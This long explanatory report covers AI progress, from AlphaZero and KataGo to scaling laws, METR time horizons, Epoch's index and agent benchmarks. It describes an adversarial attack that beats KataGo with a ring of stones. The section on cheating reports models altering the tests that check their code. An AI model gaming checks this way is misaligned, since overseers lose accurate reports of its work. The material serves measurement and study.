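Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs of its type examine millions of positions and score each one with a formula that adds up features such as the value of the remaining pieces and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. Chess experts helped to choose the features. A measure of king safety is of no use outside chess, and the designers would have to do most of their work again for another game.

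AlphaGo relied much more on learning. It combined neural networks with a search that samples promising lines of play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, removed nearly all the human knowledge of particular games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, written p, and a forecast of the result, written v. A search uses these to look ahead, and produces improved move probabilities, written π. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is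 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the middle term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the last term discourages very large weights. For example, if there are two legal moves, the network might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the search, after looking ahead, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The middle term is then −(0.9 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.55. If training moves the network's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the term falls to 0.36. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

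AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It also won 90 of 100 games against the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), and 60 of 100 against an earlier version of itself built for Go. AlphaZero played about 44 million practice games of chess, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

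AlphaZero used the same method for each game, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, starting from random weights, so nothing it learned about chess helped it with Go. Brooks had complained that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, while AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not. AlphaZero only partly resolves this complaint. Engineers could enter the new rules and train another network within hours, but a network trained on the old rules would not adjust by itself mid-game.

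DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. This was a great scientific achievement, and no person can do the same by studying a sequence. But DeepMind's researchers had to design a different network for the task rather than run AlphaZero on proteins. They built in knowledge of geometry and evolution, and trained the network on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Much like a calculator, AlphaFold is superhuman only at a narrow task.

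### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even within one game, a superhuman program can have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing itself. They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position.

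KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits", or steps of search, it makes before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

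Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

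KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was the developers' continuing practice on ring positions, the second was nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers, and the third was replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board.

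| Version under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with practice on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more practice | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
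| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers generally needed more computing to beat the defended versions of KataGo, and some attacks nearly stopped working when the program searched further. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the computing required. But KataGo mostly learned to resist attacks it had already encountered, whereas a person would see the different rings of stones as the same problem.

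### What the attacks show about learned skill

Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that practises only against copies of itself rarely meets a strategy that it would not choose. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on the forum page *Beyond the Board*. Self-play covers ordinary fights between groups of stones well but seldom produces rings, and what the network learns from those fights does not carry over to rings. An amateur who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the idea to a group of any shape, whereas KataGo seems to have learned something narrower that gives the same answers in the positions it usually sees.

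The "gift" attack exposes a similar gap. It relies on a rule against repeating an earlier position, which rarely affects the right move. KataGo receives information about this rule as an input, but its developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that another self-taught program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a zigzag chase that beginners learn. KataGo's designers dealt with ladders by programming in a feature that identifies them.

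KataGo is still superhuman at Go, despite its weakness to the ring attack. It beats professionals in normal play, and people used it for years without discovering the attack. People have blind spots too, but theirs are harder to find because nobody can train an attacker on millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion. However, a professional who lost a ring of stones would look out for rings in the next game, while KataGo will make the same mistake until somebody retrains it.

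The extrapolation argument is weaker if performance far above the human level doesn't guarantee the understanding a person would need to perform that well. Skill at Go can fail to carry over from one shape of a group of stones to another, so it may not carry over to medicine.

### The argument from the method

A more careful optimist would accept these objections but point to the training method. A chess program cannot learn Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi with almost identical settings. Plaat describes game-playing programs as moving from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence", because later methods need less knowledge of each game. If a method keeps working in new domains, it is reasonable to expect it to work in others.

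How strongly a method's successes suggest that it could produce general intelligence depends on how broadly the method is defined. AlphaZero's algorithm needs exact rules, so that it can practise by itself, and a clear result that a program can score. Few jobs provide either. "Training a neural network with backpropagation" covers far more successes, including speech recognition and protein folding, but many of these required engineers to supply a new network design, new data and a new way to measure success. A broader definition therefore leaves more of the work to engineers. A list of successes is also a biased sample, since failed projects attract less publicity.

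A separate network for every task would still be only a collection of narrow programs. The argument is much stronger when one network uses the same weights for many tasks, as a language model does.

### How text produces breadth

In pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, programmers don't define separate tasks. The network processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If training raises p from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

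The text used to train a language model contains many different tasks. After "The French word for cheese is", the model can predict the next word well only if it has learned some French. After "17 + 25 =", it needs some arithmetic, and in the middle of a computer program it needs to keep track of the program's logic. The model uses the same weights for all of these tasks, so training favours internal features that are useful in many kinds of text. Training also rewards memorising, and a model can contain both.

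Text also gives every task the same format. AlphaZero's engineers had to encode the board and legal moves of each new game, but a user can describe an unfamiliar task to a language model in a sentence, perhaps with a few examples. Companies train the model further to follow such instructions, because a pretrained network only continues the text it receives.

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the model solved about 80% of three-digit additions after seeing a few worked examples in its context window, although nobody had trained it specifically to add. OpenAI searched the training text for these problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 was not simply recalling the answers. But it solved only about 9% of five-digit additions, whereas a child who had mastered the method for three digits could use it for five. Later models do far better, but GPT-3 had learned something less than a general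 method for addition, much as KataGo had for surrounded stones.

A model can have broad skills because it was trained on nearly everything, even if it has little ability to transfer a skill from one subject to another. Such a model would be useful, but it would struggle with tasks unlike anything in its training text.

### Does training in one subject improve another?

Researchers can test whether skill transfers by training a model further in one subject and measuring its performance in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas.

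To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards those that reach the right answer. The table gives the average percentage score on four tests of each kind.

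| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics and also improved on the other reasoning tests. But on the tests of conversation, instructions and common sense, imitation more than halved the model's average score, while reinforcement learning raised it modestly. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the network's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. The damage from imitation resembles catastrophic forgetting, whereas reinforcement learning starts from solutions that the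 model can already produce, which probably helps to preserve its other abilities.

Much of the improvement in other kinds of reasoning comes from a single planning test, on which both copies rose from 10.7% to more than 65%. Because the extra training was in mathematics, part of that jump may come from learning to answer in the expected way rather than from better planning. Without that test, imitation raises the average only from 36.6% to 37.5%, while reinforcement learning raises it to 46.2%, which is still a substantial gain. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a coding test, for example, from 29.7% to 40.6%, though the extra training included no coding problems.

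This is the kind of transfer that AlphaZero lacked, but it probably depends on pretraining. Qwen3-14B's pretraining data already included a lot of code and science, so training on mathematics may have taught it to use that knowledge more carefully, for instance by working in steps and checking the result. That would improve a general skill, but it would not show that a model can master a subject it knows almost nothing about. The controlled comparison also used only one model, and others might respond differently.

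### The version that survives

Further progress in a single model with many abilities can still be evidence of growing general ability, if training the model in some subjects also improves it in subjects left out of the training. This conclusion is only probable, and it weakens as the new task becomes less like anything in the model's pretraining.

Superhuman general intelligence would require both breadth and superhuman skill, which have so far come mostly from different sources. Language models get their breadth from text that people wrote, while AlphaZero surpassed human players by practising against itself with automatic scoring. AI companies now combine the two approaches by pretraining a model on text and then using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This could plausibly produce superhuman skill at mathematics and coding. For it to also produce superhuman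 judgement in running a hospital or settling a legal dispute, the gains would have to spread to tasks where no program can check the answer. Huan and colleagues' results suggest that the gains do spread to some extent, but even their tests of conversation and common sense were short exercises with known answers.

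## What improves when neural networks are scaled up?

When a company makes a language model larger and trains it on more text, the model gets better at predicting text. A simple formula can estimate the size of this improvement in advance, but not which abilities the model will gain from it. Since 2024, much of the measured progress has probably come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check, and from letting them work longer on each question. Models have improved so quickly on such problems that some well-known tests can no longer distinguish between the best ones. Progress is harder to measure on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, and the results there are weaker so far.

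### A formula for prediction error

Averaged over a stretch of text, the loss −ln p gives a single measure of how well a language model predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarised the results in a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is never fully predictable. After "My favourite colour is", for example, several words are reasonable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these losses shrink as N and D grow.

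Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph and found that the published constants did not fit them. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives

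1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and with a hypothetical model ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times as much text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the backward pass.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss |
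| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, but the formula correctly ranks it as the better model, because Gopher had too little training text for its size. According to the formula, even an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not reach a loss below 1.892. The imaginary model does slightly better than that, but takes 100 times as much computation as Chinchilla. The typical probability given to the right token rises from 13.9% with Chinchilla to 15.2% with the imaginary model.

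The formula also helps a company decide how to use more computation. With the corrected constants, a company with 100 times as much computation should make the network about 10.6 times larger and train it on about 9.4 times as much text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended using most of any increase to enlarge the network, which in this case would have made it about 29 times larger. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers traced the disagreement to technical choices, such as which weights Kaplan's team had counted. The same paper found that Hoffmann's advice still held after various changes to the analysis.

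However, a good fit doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several sets of training runs. In one set, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large for runs far outside the fitted range as for runs within it. In a harder version of the test, its error on the distant runs was about six times the rival's. Companies that use such formulas to plan models larger than any before are always extrapolating.

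### From prediction error to abilities

The loss is an average over every kind of token, so a dramatic change in one ability can have almost no effect on it. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1% to 90%. It has gone from being unable to add to adding fairly reliably, yet its average loss has fallen by only

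(ln 0.90 − ln 0.01) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

This is about a twentieth of the gain from the hundredfold increase in computation above. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount, so one cannot tell from the loss alone which of the two has happened.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a typical task of this kind, small models do no better than chance, but scores rise steeply above a certain model size. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and suggested that further scaling might produce more of them.

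Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were an artifact of how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will produce a correct answer about 0.1% of the time. That rises to about 3% at 70% per token, 35% at 90%, and 74% at 97%. A model whose accuracy per token improves steadily will therefore seem to acquire the ability suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

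The choice of scoring doesn't explain every case. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial reasoning task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Below that number, giving partial credit does not help. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, covers experiments in which networks of the same size, differing only in their random starting weights, split into those that learned a task and those that did not. The average score across many such networks can rise gradually with size even though each network changes abruptly.

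Schaeffer's explanation probably covers many of the original examples, but the jumps can still matter in practice. Someone who uses a model to do accounts needs every digit of a total to be right, so the jump is real for that person even if the change inside the network was gradual. The dispute matters to the extrapolation argument mainly because it limits what anyone can infer from a network's size. Scaling has produced abilities that nobody planned and may produce more, but nobody can use the scaling law to predict whether a particular missing ability will appear in the next model.

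### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning adds a source of skill that doesn't depend on predicting human-written text. The program that rewards right answers may compare the model's number with the known answer or run the model's code.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to one problem and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely. Over many problems, the model more often does things that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

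If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally, which is one reason it needs pretraining first. It also gives much less guidance per token than pretraining. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token of a book, but here it may write 10,000 tokens of working and learn only whether the final answer was right.

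Companies at first spent only a small share of their computation on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share very quickly. A company that goes from 1% to 50% of a fixed budget uses 50 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, but can then at most double that amount without a bigger budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

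### Computation spent while answering

A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can carry out in one pass. A model that writes out its working can use each intermediate result as input for the next step. Longer working takes more computation. For a network of 70 billion weights, an answer of 200 tokens takes about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations, while 50,000 tokens of working take 7 × 10¹⁵, or 250 times as many.

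A user can also ask for many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the user then needs a way to recognise the right one. A program can do that for code with good tests, but not for advice about whether to close a factory.

Newer networks can also do more without written working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had to answer immediately. It could solve about half of tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The plausible range for that length is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the set. The researchers' median forecast, made with data up to April 2026, was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. So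 part of the recent improvement is in what the network can do in a single pass.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of recent progress is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

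For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds. The last figure is not a reliable estimate, because it extends the curve well beyond what the data can support,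 but it illustrates how little can be inferred about reliability from a 50% horizon.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

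In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and about every three to four months from 2024 onwards.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, so it probably underestimates how hard some tasks are. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could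 also affect the doubling time.

Doublings may also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered much of the easier range in 2023 and 2024. Their time horizons have grown faster since then, even though further increases are harder, so the easier range can't explain the recent acceleration.

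A shortage of hard tasks has been a bigger problem. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% point ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. It warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

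Cheating can change the result too. A model asked to fix a program may instead alter the test that checks it. Suppose that in ten attempts a model succeeds honestly four times, cheats twice and fails four times. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the researchers leave those attempts out. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the task falls above, below or exactly on the 50% line. In June 2026 METR published three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was scored, and did not consider the figures robust.

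Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests in November 2026 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counts against an early slowdown, though the predicted slowdown could come as late as 2027.

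### Epoch's index

Every test has a range of difficulty in which it is informative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, points out that a bad model and a terrible model both score 0% on a hard test, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100% on an easy one. Models now improve so fast that few tests stay informative for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests to get round this problem. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each test a difficulty G and a slope s, and chooses the values that best match the published scores:

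score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − G)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50% and one at 160 would score 88%. Models at 170 and 180 would score 98.2% and 99.8%, so this test could barely separate them and the index would have to rely on harder tests. The index can also compare two models that took different tests, through other models that took both tests.

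Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. If Epoch confirms it, the best score will have risen seven points in about two months. But Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, which can shift older scores by a few points. For example, Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while an earlier Epoch table had it at almost 126.

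A point on the index has no natural meaning, so a straight line on the graph does not show that ability is growing steadily. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in task length, so progress that looks steady on the index looks exponential when measured by task length. Both measures are useful for ranking models and noticing a change of pace, but neither can show that one model is twice as capable as another.

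### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Most tests reward knowledge as well as reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is meant to measure how well a model learns something new. The model plays small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. A score of 100% means winning every game with as few actions as people need, so the score is not simply the share of games won.

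The best score at launch was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the program that shows a model the game, manages its notes and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window.

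The lower figure is the fair one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness, while the higher one better shows what Astra can do with good tools. The 37-point gap came without any change to the weights, so Astra's main difficulty with the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had found out, not working out the rules. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, praised how efficiently Astra learns in new environments, but ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra a general intelligence.

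This is better evidence of breadth than any result at chess or Go, because the model had to learn unfamiliar games. But the games share a format that became public in March, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones. If so, some of the rise reflects skill at this kind of puzzle rather than at learning in general.

FrontierMath consists of original problems from professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch introduced this level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

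The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong official answers may have lowered the 2025 score, but they could explain only part of such a large rise. A more important limit is that FrontierMath checks the final answer and not the proof. It also can't test whether a model can decide which questions are worth asking, as a mathematician must, because it supplies the questions.

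### How much of the progress comes from scale?

Several things can be scaled separately, including the size of the network, the amount of training text, the amount of reinforcement learning and how much reasoning the model does on each question. Someone who says scaling caused the progress of the past two years may mean all of these, while someone who disputes this may mean only network size and training text.

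Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 is still the stronger model, so total training computation can't explain the improvement. A better explanation is that OpenAI used the computation differently, with more emphasis on reinforcement learning.

The timing fits this account. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Since September 2024, the best models without long written reasoning have gained 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall frontier. The 8-point gap may overstate what the new methods added, because companies have since put most of their effort into reasoning models and might have improved the others faster if they had worked on them more.

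Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2024 Epoch's researchers estimated that this requirement halved for language models about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, a halving time of 14 months would cut the requirement about 20-fold, and one of 5 months about 4,000-fold. That range is too wide to tell precisely how much of the progress since 2020 would have happened without bigger computers. The two causes also depend on each other, since researchers need a lot of computation to find out which methods work at large scale.

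METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation, reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's researchers using AI.

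Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

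In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to the tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code, rather than to the network or its training. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support him. However, Astra also did well when it had to answer at once, without written working, and such tools can't explain that.

### How general are the gains?

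The same models now lead in programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games, whereas separate programs mastered chess and protein folding. The index would also fit the data badly if each model were good at one test and poor at the others. The models' breadth is real, but a computer can score nearly all of the tests. Such tests are convenient both for measuring models and for training them by reinforcement learning, so the most data exists for the skills that should improve fastest.

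Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures and found one in the three that concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found none in the fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models have no access to outside tools. Epoch warns that it could have missed one there because it had only about a year of earlier data.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and both are close to METR's own work, but the results are consistent with a finding from Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models also struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, which needs more sustained learning than solving a short puzzle.

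AI agents have also improved at real work, not only on published tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large, but the success rates are still well below what a 50% horizon of 12 hours or more would suggest. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

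Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used as the baseline. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, whereas a company's own researchers already know the code and could finish the same task several times faster. A model can therefore have a long horizon by METR's standard and a much shorter one by OpenAI's. The rest of the gap probably arises because ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. METR's tasks require no cooperation with anyone else, rarely involve scarce resources and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes.

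Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, but 35% at launching one and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A new model can also get worse in some respects while improving in others. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using a rival model for most of his work.

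## What do current networks still do badly, and what do the failures show?

Current networks do badly at long tasks that require them to keep track of changing information, notice their own mistakes or judge whether a result is good enough. Most failures that researchers have measured repeatedly have shrunk as new models came out, which is evidence against a fixed limit on what networks can do. Poor judgement in open-ended research may be harder to fix, but there are few tests of it. Some critics say they have proved that present methods can't produce human-like intelligence, but the most detailed of these proofs has a serious gap.

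### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, can finish office work by itself. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It has to read the company's rules, match receipts to emails and bank records, and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives halfway through and changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

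When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 83.5% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

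The agents could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Less than 7% of their activity went into recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it finished.

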